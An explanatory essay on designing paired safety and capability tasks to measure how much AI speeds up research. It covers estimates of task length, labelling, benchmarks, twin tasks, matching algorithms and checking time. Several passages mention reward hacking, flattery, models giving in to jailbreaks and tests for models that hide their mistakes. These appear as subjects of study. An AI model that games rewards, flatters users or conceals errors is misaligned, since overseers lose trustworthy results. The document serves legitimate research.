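Few long tasks have measured times. METR's revised suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cost is probably the main reason so few long tasks have been timed. Timing three people on one 32-hour task takes 96 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a cost comparison described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this comes to $14,400 for one of the two tasks in a pair.

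Companies also rely on estimates of task length. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026.

When matching tasks, the size of an error in estimated length matters less than whether it is the same in both fields. If experts guess 30% too low on every task, two tasks estimated at eight hours will still be equally long. If they guess 30% too low only on safety tasks, the safety task in each pair will be about 1.4 times as long as its partner.

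#### Expert guesses

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial modelling tasks, provides one of the few direct checks on expert time estimates. A finance professional who helped design the tasks estimated that they would take 8 to 16 hours each, averaging 12.5. The analysts who did them took 6.5 to 35 hours, averaging over 18. The estimate was for someone working efficiently with familiar methods, while the analysts had to follow unfamiliar rules about what to produce and spent time on extras such as presentation slides. The order of the tasks also affected the times, because analysts had already built one financial model when they started on a related one.

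People can make the same mistakes with research tasks, and the person who writes a task is especially likely to. A safety researcher who invents a task knows which approach works, so their estimate of its length leaves out the time needed to find that approach. If the capability tasks come from logs of finished work and the safety tasks are newly written, only the safety estimates will have this error.

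Time estimates can also be less accurate for some task lengths than for others. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with their contractors' times and found that they were too low mainly on the easiest tasks. A field with more short tasks would therefore have larger errors.

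#### Time logs and memory

Timesheets and the timestamps on code changes take little effort to collect because the work has already happened. There is little evidence on their accuracy, but METR's cost comparison for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, illustrates one weakness. METR interviewed two leading contributors about how long their improvements had taken, and asked the AI model Opus 4.6 to estimate the same thing. Both estimates were about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed.

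The agreement is not very reassuring, because nobody timed the work and METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors also said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A log of successful changes would omit that time and make exploratory research look much shorter than it was. Routine engineering involves fewer failed attempts, so its logs would be more accurate.

#### Estimates by a language model

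Asking a language model how long a task would take costs almost nothing, and its answers are fairly stable. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that two recent models, Fable and Sol, changed their estimates by only about 3% when the question referred to "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional". Stable estimates can still be wrong, and their accuracy may depend on how well known the task is. The models occasionally named the person who first completed the task, which suggests that they were partly recalling a known case. Such estimates may therefore be more accurate for famous problems than for obscure ones, and capability research probably has more famous problems.

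*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task length indirectly. It infers a difficulty score for each task from which AI models succeed at it, then converts the score into the time a human would need. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of its estimates were between half and twice the time that the first human solvers took. It also did better than asking a language model to estimate the time directly.

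However, this method infers a task's length from how well AI does on it, so a paired study can't use it. Suppose AI is worse at safety tasks than at capability tasks of the same length. Its failures would make the safety tasks seem longer than they are, so they would be paired with capability tasks that take people longer and that AI also does poorly on. The measured speedups would then be similar, hiding the real gap.

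### Length and difficulty

A routine task and a hard one can take the same time. Labelling a thousand chatbot replies might take a researcher eight hours, and so might finding a subtle bug in a training program. An AI model could do nearly all of the labelling in minutes but give no help with the bug. Matching on time alone would treat the two tasks as equivalent.

Two of METR's coding problems each took a maintainer five minutes but differed greatly in difficulty for AI models. One required simple comments in ten Python files, and the models of the time never completed it in about 30 attempts. The other was a small fix elsewhere in the same project, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on it in all five of its attempts. Over many tasks, human time predicts the average success rate of AI models well, but Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they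 are for models.

A paired study should match tasks on how difficult they are for people, since their difficulty for AI is part of the result. The simplest measure is the share of qualified people who finish the task within a generous time limit. The time limit and payment have to be the same for all tasks, or the success rate will partly measure people's patience. Estimating the success rate well also takes many attempts. If half of all qualified people can do a task, there is a one-in-eight chance that a group of four will all succeed or all fail.

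The spread of times is a useful second measure. Suppose three people take seven, eight and nine hours on one task, and two, eight and 32 hours on another. The geometric mean is about eight hours for both tasks, but the first is probably steady work, while the second seems to depend on whether a person has the right idea early. The standard deviation of the log times is the natural measure of spread, and it is 0.13 for the first task and 1.39 for the second. Some of the spread comes from differences in skill between people, so the same group should do both tasks where possible.

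When timing people is too expensive, experts can rank tasks by comparing them two at a time. They answer a question such as "Which of these would a competent researcher be more likely to fail, given eight hours?" People often find this easier than giving a number, and it separates difficulty from length because the question fixes the time. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the answers into a difficulty score $\theta$ for each task, chosen so that

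$$P(\text{experts judge } i \text{ harder than } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If two tasks' difficulty scores differ by one point, experts call the higher-scoring one harder about 73% of the time. Forty tasks form 780 possible pairs, but experts need to compare only a well-chosen sample of them. Some comparisons must pair a safety task with a capability task, since otherwise the scores from the two fields have no common scale. The experts need to know both fields, because people tend to underrate the difficulty of work they have never done. Even then, the scores are opinions about difficulty.

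### Why tasks with equal estimates can differ in length

Even unbiased estimates of task length can lead to mismatched pairs when one field's tasks are longer on average, because of regression to the mean. Suppose safety tasks average 16 hours and capability tasks average four, and a researcher pairs one of each because both are estimated at eight hours. Eight hours is unusually short for a safety task and unusually long for a capability task, so the safety estimate is more likely to be too low and the capability estimate too high. The safety task will therefore probably take longer.

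The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the estimate. Let $\tau$ be the logarithm of a task's true time and $\mu$ the average of $\tau$ in its field. The estimate is $x = \tau + e$, where the error $e$ averages zero and is unrelated to $\tau$. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between tasks:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

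The best straight-line prediction of $\tau$ from $x$ has a slope equal to the covariance of $\tau$ and $x$ divided by the variance of $x$. Since the error is unrelated to $\tau$, the covariance is just $\operatorname{Var}(\tau)$, and the slope is $r$. The line passes through the field's average, so

$$E[\tau \mid x] = \mu + r(x-\mu) = r\,x + (1-r)\,\mu$$

This is exact if log times and errors are normally distributed, and a reasonable approximation otherwise. Suppose the reliability is 0.7 and the averages above are geometric means. The expected true times are then

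$$\text{safety: } \exp(0.7\ln 8 + 0.3\ln 16) \approx 9.8 \text{ hours}$$

$$\text{capability: } \exp(0.7\ln 8 + 0.3\ln 4) \approx 6.5 \text{ hours}$$

The safety task is still about 1.5 times as long as its partner. Requiring a closer match wouldn't help, because the estimates were already identical. In general, the remaining ratio is the ratio of the two field averages raised to the power $1-r$, where $r$ is the reliability. Here that is $4^{0.3}$. With a reliability of 0.45, it would be more than 2.

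Reliability can easily fall below 0.7. If the true log times in a field have a standard deviation of 1, a reliability of 0.7 means the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Reliability depends on the tasks as well as the estimator. The same errors give a lower reliability in a field whose tasks are all similar in length, because the true times vary less.

The effect on the speedup gap depends on how the researcher then measures the time without AI. In the earlier task-length example, speedups are the same in both fields and fall as tasks get longer. With those speedups, if new participants do both tasks without AI, the difference in length between the capability task (6.5 hours) and the safety task (9.8 hours) produces a false gap of about 1.15. If the researcher instead saves money by using the original eight-hour estimate for both tasks, the false gap grows to about 1.7,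 because eight hours is too high for the capability task and too low for the safety task. So a study shouldn't use the same estimate to choose its tasks and to calculate their speedups.

### Reducing the error

One remedy is to measure each task more than once. Averaging $k$ independent estimates raises the reliability from $r$ to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.7$, averaging two estimates gives 0.82 and averaging four gives 0.90. In the example, four estimates reduce the remaining difference in length from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.14. This requires the errors to be independent. If four experts all forget the time people lose to dead ends, averaging their estimates won't correct that error.

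Repeated measurement also shows how reliable the estimates are. When two people separately time or estimate the same tasks, the correlation between their log times is an estimate of $r$. The researcher should calculate it within each field, because the large difference between the fields' averages would inflate a correlation calculated across both.

With $r$ and the two averages, a researcher can match on the corrected time instead of the raw estimate. To get tasks with an expected true time of eight hours in both fields, the researcher would pair a safety task estimated at about 5.9 hours with a capability task estimated at about 10.8 hours. The correction depends on an accurate value of $r$. If the true reliability is 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.7, the capability task in each pair will be about 1.5 times as long as the safety task, a worse mismatch than the factor of 1.15 with no correction.

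It is safer to draw the tasks from sources where the two fields have similar lengths, such as projects that students in the same programme finished in the same term. If the averages are ten hours for safety and seven for capability, the remaining ratio falls to about 1.1, or 1.2 if the reliability drops to 0.5 because the tasks are more alike. The ratio therefore doesn't depend much on the exact value of $r$. Discarding every safety task with an estimate above 12 hours doesn't create such a source, because the eight-hour tasks that remain are the same ones as before and their expected true time is still 9.8 hours.

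## Building the pairs

### Labelling the tasks

A researcher first has to decide which tasks are safety work and which are capability work, and some tasks are both. Suppose a team wants to train a chatbot to stop agreeing with whatever its user believes. Flattery misleads people, which is a safety problem, but it also produces wrong answers, which a company selling the chatbot would want to fix. The researcher needs a written rule for such cases before measuring any speedups, and the people who apply it shouldn't know how much AI helped on each task.

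Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a rule of this kind when they used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and general machine learning. The first pass kept every paper that might be about safety or ethics. The second pass, which used worked examples of borderline cases, scored whether that concern was a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal, and papers where it was only a side note were removed. Of the 3,172 papers classified as safety research in the first pass, 2,182 remained after the second.

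The same scale works for tasks if raters apply it twice, once to the safety aim and once to the capability aim:

| | Capability aim absent or a side note | Capability aim central |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety aim central** | Safety task | Dual-use task |
| **Safety aim absent or a side note** | Leave out | Capability task |

Raters also need worked examples, because sensible people draw the boundary of safety in different places. Silva and Oduro's rule puts research on social bias in language models under ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a problem of highly capable systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, includes social bias among its ten alignment failures. A rater who followed Silva and Oduro would disagree with one who followed the Anthropic study about most tasks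 on social bias.

At least two people should label every task independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each rater assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 tasks capability and 10 safety, and agree on 84 of them. They would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. Of the 18 tasks that at least one rater called safety, both raters chose that label for only two. If each had called half of the tasks safety, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

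Silva and Oduro's check had a milder form of this problem. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of decisions about whether a paper's concern was central, but kappa was 0.46, partly because 77% of the papers passed. They also report a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels. AC1 may be too reassuring for a paired study. It is 0.80 in the 100-task example, even though the raters can't agree on which tasks are the safety tasks. A paired study would do better to report the counts themselves and have raters label a sample with similar numbers from each field.

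Kappa is designed for cases where the same two people rate everything. If the pairs of raters vary, or if the labels form a scale from safety through dual use to capability, Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable, since it can treat a disagreement between neighbouring labels as less serious than one between opposite ends. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used alpha to measure agreement among 16 volunteers, who scored reports on the social impacts of AI models in varying pairs. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones.

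Dual-use tasks don't belong on either side of a pair. Chen and colleagues class hallucination as an alignment failure, but reducing it also obviously improves the product, so pairing that task with a capability task would partly compare capability work with itself. If the budget allows, the researcher can still time dual-use tasks and calculate the unmatched gap twice, counting them all as safety tasks and then all as capability tasks. If the two figures differ widely, the result depends on labelling.

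Models' test scores offer another check on the labels. If scores on a safety test rise with general ability, work to raise them is hard to distinguish from capability work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between models' capability and their scores on misalignment tests among 21 models, but only −0.16 when the panel grew to 40. Models of similar capability also scored differently on safety depending on which organisation made them. The tests therefore seem to measure something besides capability, though the correlation changed so much between panels that neither figure seems reliable.

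### Describing a task by its phases

Two tasks with the right labels and the same length can still involve quite different work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a way to describe the difference. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague for this purpose (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies and grouped them into six phases.

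OpenAI has since used the list to classify what its researchers delegate to agents. The table gives its short descriptions of the phases and an invented example of how two eight-hour tasks might divide across those phases.

| Phase | What it covers | Safety task | Capability task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | 5% | 5% |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | 25% | 10% |
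| Build | Code and datasets | 20% | 45% |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | 10% | 20% |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 30% | 15% |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 10% | 5% |

A simple measure of the difference between two profiles is the share of hours that would have to move between phases to make them equal. Here, 35% of the safety task's hours would have to move into Build and Run. As with the shares of coding time discussed earlier, this difference alone can create a gap in speedup. If AI sped up building by a factor of 4 and everything else by 1.25, the speedups would be 1.81 for the capability task and 1.45 for the safety task, a gap of 1.25.

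Epoch AI's phases suit this purpose because it split any task whose parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, so tasks with similar profiles should respond to AI in similar ways. It also decided against grouping tasks by stage of model development, such as pre-training and post-training, partly because activities like writing experiment code would then appear under several headings. The resulting list applies to both safety and capability research. However, it describes work at large AI companies, and Epoch AI calls it a first attempt based on reading and brainstorming, so it may miss some of what small safety organisations do.

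The people who provide the human baseline times can record the profile as they work, for instance by noting their current phase every 15 minutes. Guessing it afterwards is riskier, because they may well remember an interesting idea better than two days of debugging. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described hypotheses as quick to come up with and implementation as slow.

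Epoch AI also rated how much it thinks current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task). A paired study shouldn't match on these ratings, for the same reason that it shouldn't match on a task's difficulty for AI.

### Choosing pairs from existing benchmarks

The easiest way to build pairs is to reuse existing, tested tasks. RE-Bench is an obvious source of capability tasks because it consists of open-ended machine learning research problems with human baselines. Kwa and colleagues used it alongside HCAST in their time horizon work.

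*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each of its 28 tasks combines one of four small models with one of seven target tests. The agent has ten hours and a single H100 graphics processor (GPU). It gets no starter code or training data, but it can use the internet. The target tests include school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, calling software tools and medical advice.

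Each agent's score is its average result on the seven tests, with more weight on those where the companies' own post-training had helped least. When Rank and colleagues ran the benchmark, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5% and the companies' official versions 51.1%. Newer models have come out since, so the agents' scores are probably out of date. The spread between tests may be more useful for building pairs. The best agent's models scored 75.9% on tool calls and 5.0% on competition mathematics, so tasks that share a format and a budget can evidently differ a lot in difficulty.

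On the safety side, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests agents on interpretability. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In each of 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates. The agent writes its own test texts, sends up to 64 at a time to a tool that shows which features respond, and then submits one feature.

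The score averages three parts. *Rank* compares how prominently the chosen feature and an expert's choice respond to the concept. *Activation* measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that don't. *Steering* measures how much more the model writes in line with the concept when the evaluators strengthen the feature. Features picked by experts scored 85.56 overall, and those picked by the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.82. The agents came close to the experts on *Activation*, but the best of them scored 31.47 on *Steering*, against the experts' 57.75. Tan and colleagues motivate the work by the need to monitor and audit models, so these count as safety tasks under a rule based on stated aims. Many of the concepts, such as cats and job postings, have nothing to do with danger.

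Chen and colleagues' ten alignment failures are a second pool of safety tasks. Their agents fine-tuned small models to reduce one failure at a time, such as flattery or giving in to jailbreaks.

| | PostTrainBench | SAEScientist-Bench | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Capability | Safety | Safety |
| Result | A fine-tuned model | The number of one feature | A fine-tuned model |
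| Size of the model studied | 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | About 2 to 7 billion |
| Budget | 10 hours on one H100 | Probing tool, no limit on steps | 30 minutes of training per attempt on one H200, up to 48 hours of attempts |
| Internet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | One test | Three measures, averaged | Three to five tests that must all improve |
| Human reference | Companies' official models | Features picked by experts | 30 ideas from 28 researchers |

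PostTrainBench and the alignment failures are the closest match. In both, someone fine-tunes a small open model on one GPU and gets an automatic score. The remaining differences mostly make the safety task harder. Its agents had to improve several tests at once, and they couldn't use a stronger model to produce training data or keep any method that significantly lowered general ability. One test of general ability was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that PostTrainBench uses as a target.

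Pairing PostTrainBench with SAEScientist-Bench is much less promising. Both have automatic scores and an expert reference, but the work in SAEScientist-Bench is nearly all Design and Analyse, while the work in PostTrainBench is mostly Build and Run. An agent in SAEScientist-Bench mostly designs test texts and interprets measurements; Claude Opus 5 wrote about 78 texts and tested about 80 features per task. In one PostTrainBench attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than half of its ten hours on a single training run that never finished.

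Pairing RE-Bench with either safety pool would give human baselines on the capability side only. According to Rank and colleagues, PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom in their choice of methods and data than earlier benchmarks do. RE-Bench's problems are more closely defined, so they are nearer to SAEScientist-Bench in how much they leave open, but they involve developing models, while SAEScientist-Bench involves probing a finished one. The work in RE-Bench is more like that in the alignment failures, but the human references still don't match, because Chen and colleagues' researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't run or refine it.

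The references in the table give the quality that experts or companies achieved, but a paired study also needs the time a person takes to reach a set standard, which none of them gives. The ten hours in PostTrainBench doesn't supply this time because it is a limit, and many agents never came near it. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped after two or three hours. A researcher who borrowed these tasks would still have to choose a pass mark for each and pay people to reach it.

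Other pools have similar gaps. *ResearchGym* (2026) starts agents from a realistic code repository and compares their results with the best published ones, but the results vary greatly between runs. On one task, the best of three attempts scored 80.4 and the average was about 31. An agent this unreliable may often miss the pass mark, leaving no completion time to record. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving agents the documents, meeting notes and code from finished research projects and comparing how well they continue the work with what the people did. This would add realistic safety tasks that no benchmark covers, but it shares the weaknesses of time logs, especially unrecorded hours spent on failed ideas.

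### Writing twins from one skeleton

The mismatches above arise because different people wrote the tasks for different purposes. A researcher can avoid many of them by writing both tasks of a pair from one template that fixes everything except the aim. The invented example below turns the best-fitting combination above into such a pair.

Each participant gets the same open model with about two billion parameters and a training script that already works. The job is to raise the model's score on 500 hidden questions to a stated target. In the safety task, every question comes with an opinion from the user, which is wrong half of the time, and the model has to give the right answer anyway. In the capability task, the questions are school arithmetic problems. The skeleton holds these properties fixed:

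- the model, the code, and the length and layout of the instructions
- the GPU, the total training time and the limit on working hours
- a maximum of 5,000 training examples, none of them written by a stronger model
- the number of hidden questions, the form of the answers (one word or number) and exact matching as the scoring method
- ten opportunities to see the score
- two tests of general ability, one of knowledge and one of following instructions, on which the model must not get significantly worse
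- the final product, which is the trained model and half a page describing the method

Chen and colleagues used a model of this size in their work on flattery and ran the same kinds of general test. Their third test, arithmetic, has to be dropped because it is now the target of the other task in the pair.

The hardest thing to equalise is the target score. One could borrow Chen and colleagues' measure of progress and ask both participants to close the same share of the distance to a perfect score:

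$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Published results suggest that this would produce poorly matched pairs. With the full setup, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 23% of the distance on flattery in one experiment and 29% in another. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 raised the average score on GSM8K from 20.4% to 55.9%, which closes 45% of the distance. The two studies used different models, and the flattery figure combines several tests, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a common target of 30% could easily be out of reach for flattery and routine for arithmetic. It would be better to have a few people try both tasks without AI and set each target at the level that half of them reach within the time limit.

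Even with well-chosen targets, the twins would differ in several ways:

| Property | Flattery task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The participant has to write or generate most of it | Large public collections exist |
| Length of training examples | Short answers | Worked solutions, which take longer to train on |
| What the score leaves out | The model may still flatter people in long conversations | Little, since a right answer is usually a real success |
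| Published methods | Few | Many |
| Participants' background | Mostly safety researchers have done it before | Many machine learning researchers have |

The difference in the training data row changes the work itself the most. Preparing data belongs to the Build phase, where AI tends to help a lot, so the flattery participant may get a larger speedup for a reason that has little to do with safety. Giving both participants a ready-made dataset would remove the difference but leave each of them less to do. The differences in published material and in the participants' experience tend to make the flattery participant's speedup smaller. Flattery has already been explored to some extent, though. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for it, 98% used the same approach, training the model on its own answers that don't give in to the user.

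A less obvious difference is that one task needs questions where the user is right, because a model that contradicted every user would otherwise get full marks. The arithmetic task has no equivalent, so its participant has one fewer way to fail. Chance also affects the two tasks unequally if their targets are far apart. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 percentage points near 50% and 1.3 near 90%, so a lucky pass is more likely on the task with the target closer to 50%.

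Writing these differences down makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose AI speeds up the arithmetic task by a factor of 3 and the flattery task by a factor of 2. A task's aim can't by itself slow anyone down, so the 1.5-fold gap must come from a difference in the table, a difference the researcher overlooked, or noise. The researcher can test the differences in the table by changing one row at a time.

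Twins also have a statistical weakness, because pairs built from the same skeleton aren't independent evidence. The ten alignment failures and seven target tests could supply seven pairs from this skeleton, but if the AI model happened to be good at working with the training script, that would speed up all 14 tasks and might shrink or enlarge the gap in every pair. Using several skeletons with a few twins each is safer. One skeleton might ask for 100 test questions that reveal whether a model hides its mistakes (the safety twin) or can plan ten steps ahead (the capability twin). Another might ask the participant to make a program 20% faster, where the program is a filter for dangerous requests in the safety twin and a text generator in the capability twin.

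### Matching by algorithm

With a large collection of tasks, a researcher can measure each task's properties and pair the tasks using an algorithm, which usually combines a few rules.

Paired tasks have to agree exactly on some properties, such as whether they have an automatic scorer and whether they need a GPU. The researcher sorts the tasks into groups, or strata, by these properties and pairs them only within a stratum. The strata quickly become small. Two yes-or-no properties, combined with which of the six phases is longest, already make 24 strata. A pool of 60 safety tasks would then average 2.5 per stratum, and many of those tasks would have no capability task in their stratum to pair with.

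For length, the researcher sets a caliper, the largest difference allowed within a pair. Since speedups are ratios, the caliper should apply to the logarithm of the time. With a caliper of a factor of $k$, a safety task of length $t_S$ can join a capability task of length $t_C$ only if

$$|\ln t_S - \ln t_C| \le \ln k$$

A distance then summarises how far apart two tasks are on everything else:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{x_k - y_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

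Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two tasks' values of property $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that property across all tasks. Suppose an eight-hour safety task that 80% of people finish has two possible partners: a 12-hour task that 50% finish and a 20-hour task that 75% finish. If the standard deviations are 1 for log time and 20 percentage points for the success rate, the distances are 1.55 and 0.95. The algorithm therefore picks the 20-hour task unless the caliper rules it out, so a caliper is useful even when the distance already includes time. If properties are strongly correlated, as length and failure probably are, the Mahalanobis distance is better because it avoids counting the same difference twice.

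The remaining step is to decide who gets which partner. An invented example has safety tasks of 4 and 8 hours, capability tasks of 10 and 20 hours, and a caliper of a factor of 3:

| | Capability, 10 hours | Capability, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety, 4 hours** | 2.5 | 5 (not allowed) |
| **Safety, 8 hours** | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The obvious method matches the closest tasks first, which pairs the 8-hour task with the 10-hour one. The remaining 4-hour and 20-hour tasks differ in length by a factor of 5, which is too far apart to match, so the result is one pair. Optimal assignment compares all the combinations and, among those that give the most pairs, picks the one with the smallest total distance. It pairs 4 hours with 10 and 8 hours with 20, which gives two pairs. Standard software does this almost instantly for hundreds of tasks.

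More pairs aren't always better, though. The single pair has a mismatch of 1.25, while both optimal pairs have a mismatch of 2.5, with the capability task longer each time. In the earlier task-length example, the speedup fell roughly in proportion to the cube root of a task's length. By that rule, a mismatch of 2.5 would produce a false gap of about 0.74 in favour of safety, and a mismatch of 1.25 would produce one of 0.93. The same rule suggests a caliper of about 1.3 on the ratio of lengths in a pair, which would keep the false gap from length alone below 10%. A wider caliper does less harm if the capability task is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, because the errors then partly cancel.

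Algorithmic matching is also expensive because the researcher has to measure the properties of every task, including those that end up unmatched. Timing one person on each of 120 eight-hour tasks would cost $144,000 at the $150 an hour mentioned earlier. If half of the tasks went unmatched, half of that money would have been spent on tasks that aren't in any pair. The researcher could pair tasks by estimated length and time only the chosen ones, but regression to the mean would then make some of the matches worse. Using one capability task in several pairs also saves money, but an odd result on that task would affect all of them.

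Whichever method the researcher uses, the pairs should be final before anyone sees how long any task takes with AI. Otherwise, the researcher could easily drop a pair for reasons that seem good only because of the result.

### Work that has no partner

Twins are the best matched of the three kinds of pairs, but they cover the least safety research. The skeleton above fits alignment training, which accounts for 18% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection. It might be possible to write skeletons for interpretability (35%) and red-teaming (19%), but it would be harder for agent foundations, a theoretical field with 1.7% of the papers, or for policy and governance.

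Threat modelling, which means working out how an AI system could cause harm, is hard to pair. It has no score and often no code, and experts have to judge the resulting document. It could still be paired loosely, for example by matching a threat model for an agent that reads people's email with a memo on which weaknesses the company's next model should fix. Both tasks involve a day of reading and thinking followed by writing. They are poorly matched on almost everything else, but including the pair may tell us more about this kind of work than leaving it out.

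Counts of papers probably understate how much safety work is hard to measure. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers mainly concern AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and 94% rely on automated metrics. They note that the field developed mainly outside universities, so conference papers are likely to overrepresent the parts that are easy to measure.

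A study should therefore report what it discarded, at which step, and how many hours of work the discarded tasks represent. In this invented example, the study starts with 60 safety tasks:

| Step | Safety tasks left | Hours of work left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 60 | 900 |
| After removing dual-use and disputed tasks | 50 | 760 |
| After finding a capability task in the same stratum | 36 | 430 |
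| After applying the caliper | 28 | 270 |

Almost half of the tasks survive but only 30% of the hours, because long tasks were less likely to find a partner. Suppose AI speeds up the surviving tasks by a factor of 2 and the discarded ones by 1.2. The speedup over all 900 hours is then

$$\frac{1}{0.3/2 + 0.7/1.2} \approx 1.4$$

so quoting the matched figure for safety research as a whole would exaggerate how much AI helps. The researcher can't know the figure of 1.2 without timing some discarded tasks with and without AI. Even a handful, drawn at random, would give a rough idea of whether the discarded work behaves like the rest. The same goes for discarded capability tasks, such as keeping a cluster of thousands of GPUs running, which have few counterparts in safety research.

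## Verifiability

Two tasks can match in length, difficulty and type of work and still differ in verifiability. Suppose a capability task and a safety task each take a person ten hours without AI. With AI, the work takes one hour on either task, but checking it takes one hour on the capability task and five on the safety task. The speedups are 10/2 = 5 and 10/6 ≈ 1.7. The speedup gap is a factor of 3, although AI did the work equally fast on both tasks.

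### How verifiability changes speedup

The gap in this example comes from checking time. No matter how fast the AI is, the speedup stays below the time without AI divided by the checking time. This limit is 10 for the capability task and 2 for the safety task. A better model therefore widens the gap unless it also shortens the checking. If the AI took five hours to do the work, the speedups would be 1.7 and 1, a gap of 1.7. If it took six minutes, they would be 9.1 and 2.0, a gap of 4.6.

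A study has to treat checking the same way with and without AI. Suppose a colleague also reviews the work done without AI, and takes as long as they would to review the AI-assisted work. AI then cuts the capability task from 11 hours to two and the safety task from 15 to six, so the capability speedup is 2.2 times the safety speedup, not 3 times.

An automatic score also lets an agent keep trying without help. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of solving the task. An agent that can score its own attempts and has time for 150 of them has about a 95% chance of finding a solution ($1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$). If a person has to judge every attempt and has time for only five, the chance is about 10%.

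Models have also had more practice on tasks with scores. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. An automatic score is an easy way to provide that reward. Some people expect the resulting skill to spread to tasks without scores, and point out that models already write well. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reply in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people judge writing fairly reliably, so training on human feedback can explain why models write well. Their writing ability is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

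Writing a scorer for a safety task lets agents iterate against a score and makes their work quicker to check, but the model still lacks practice on tasks of that kind. A researcher can measure how much access to a score helps by running two versions of one task, one where participants and their agents can see the score at any time and one where only the organisers see it, after the work is finished.

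Building a scorer takes time too. Suppose a scorer takes 40 hours to write, after which a ten-hour task takes one hour with AI and needs no checking. If the scorer is used for 20 such tasks, it adds two hours to each, and the speedup is 3.3. If it is used for only one, the speedup is 0.24. Capability tasks can often use an existing public benchmark, so a study that ignores the time spent building scorers will overstate the speedup on safety tasks that needed a new one.

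### Agents with a score

Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures shows what agents can do on safety work that has scores. Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel on each failure, which produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. The best methods closed between 26% (on flattery) and 96% (on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its goal instead of doing what the user wants) of the gap to a perfect score. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, instead of several scores to improve at once, their methods didn't generalise.

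The comparison with people is harder to interpret. On the seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, so some of the agents' lead is probably due to feedback and not to AI. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of them would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

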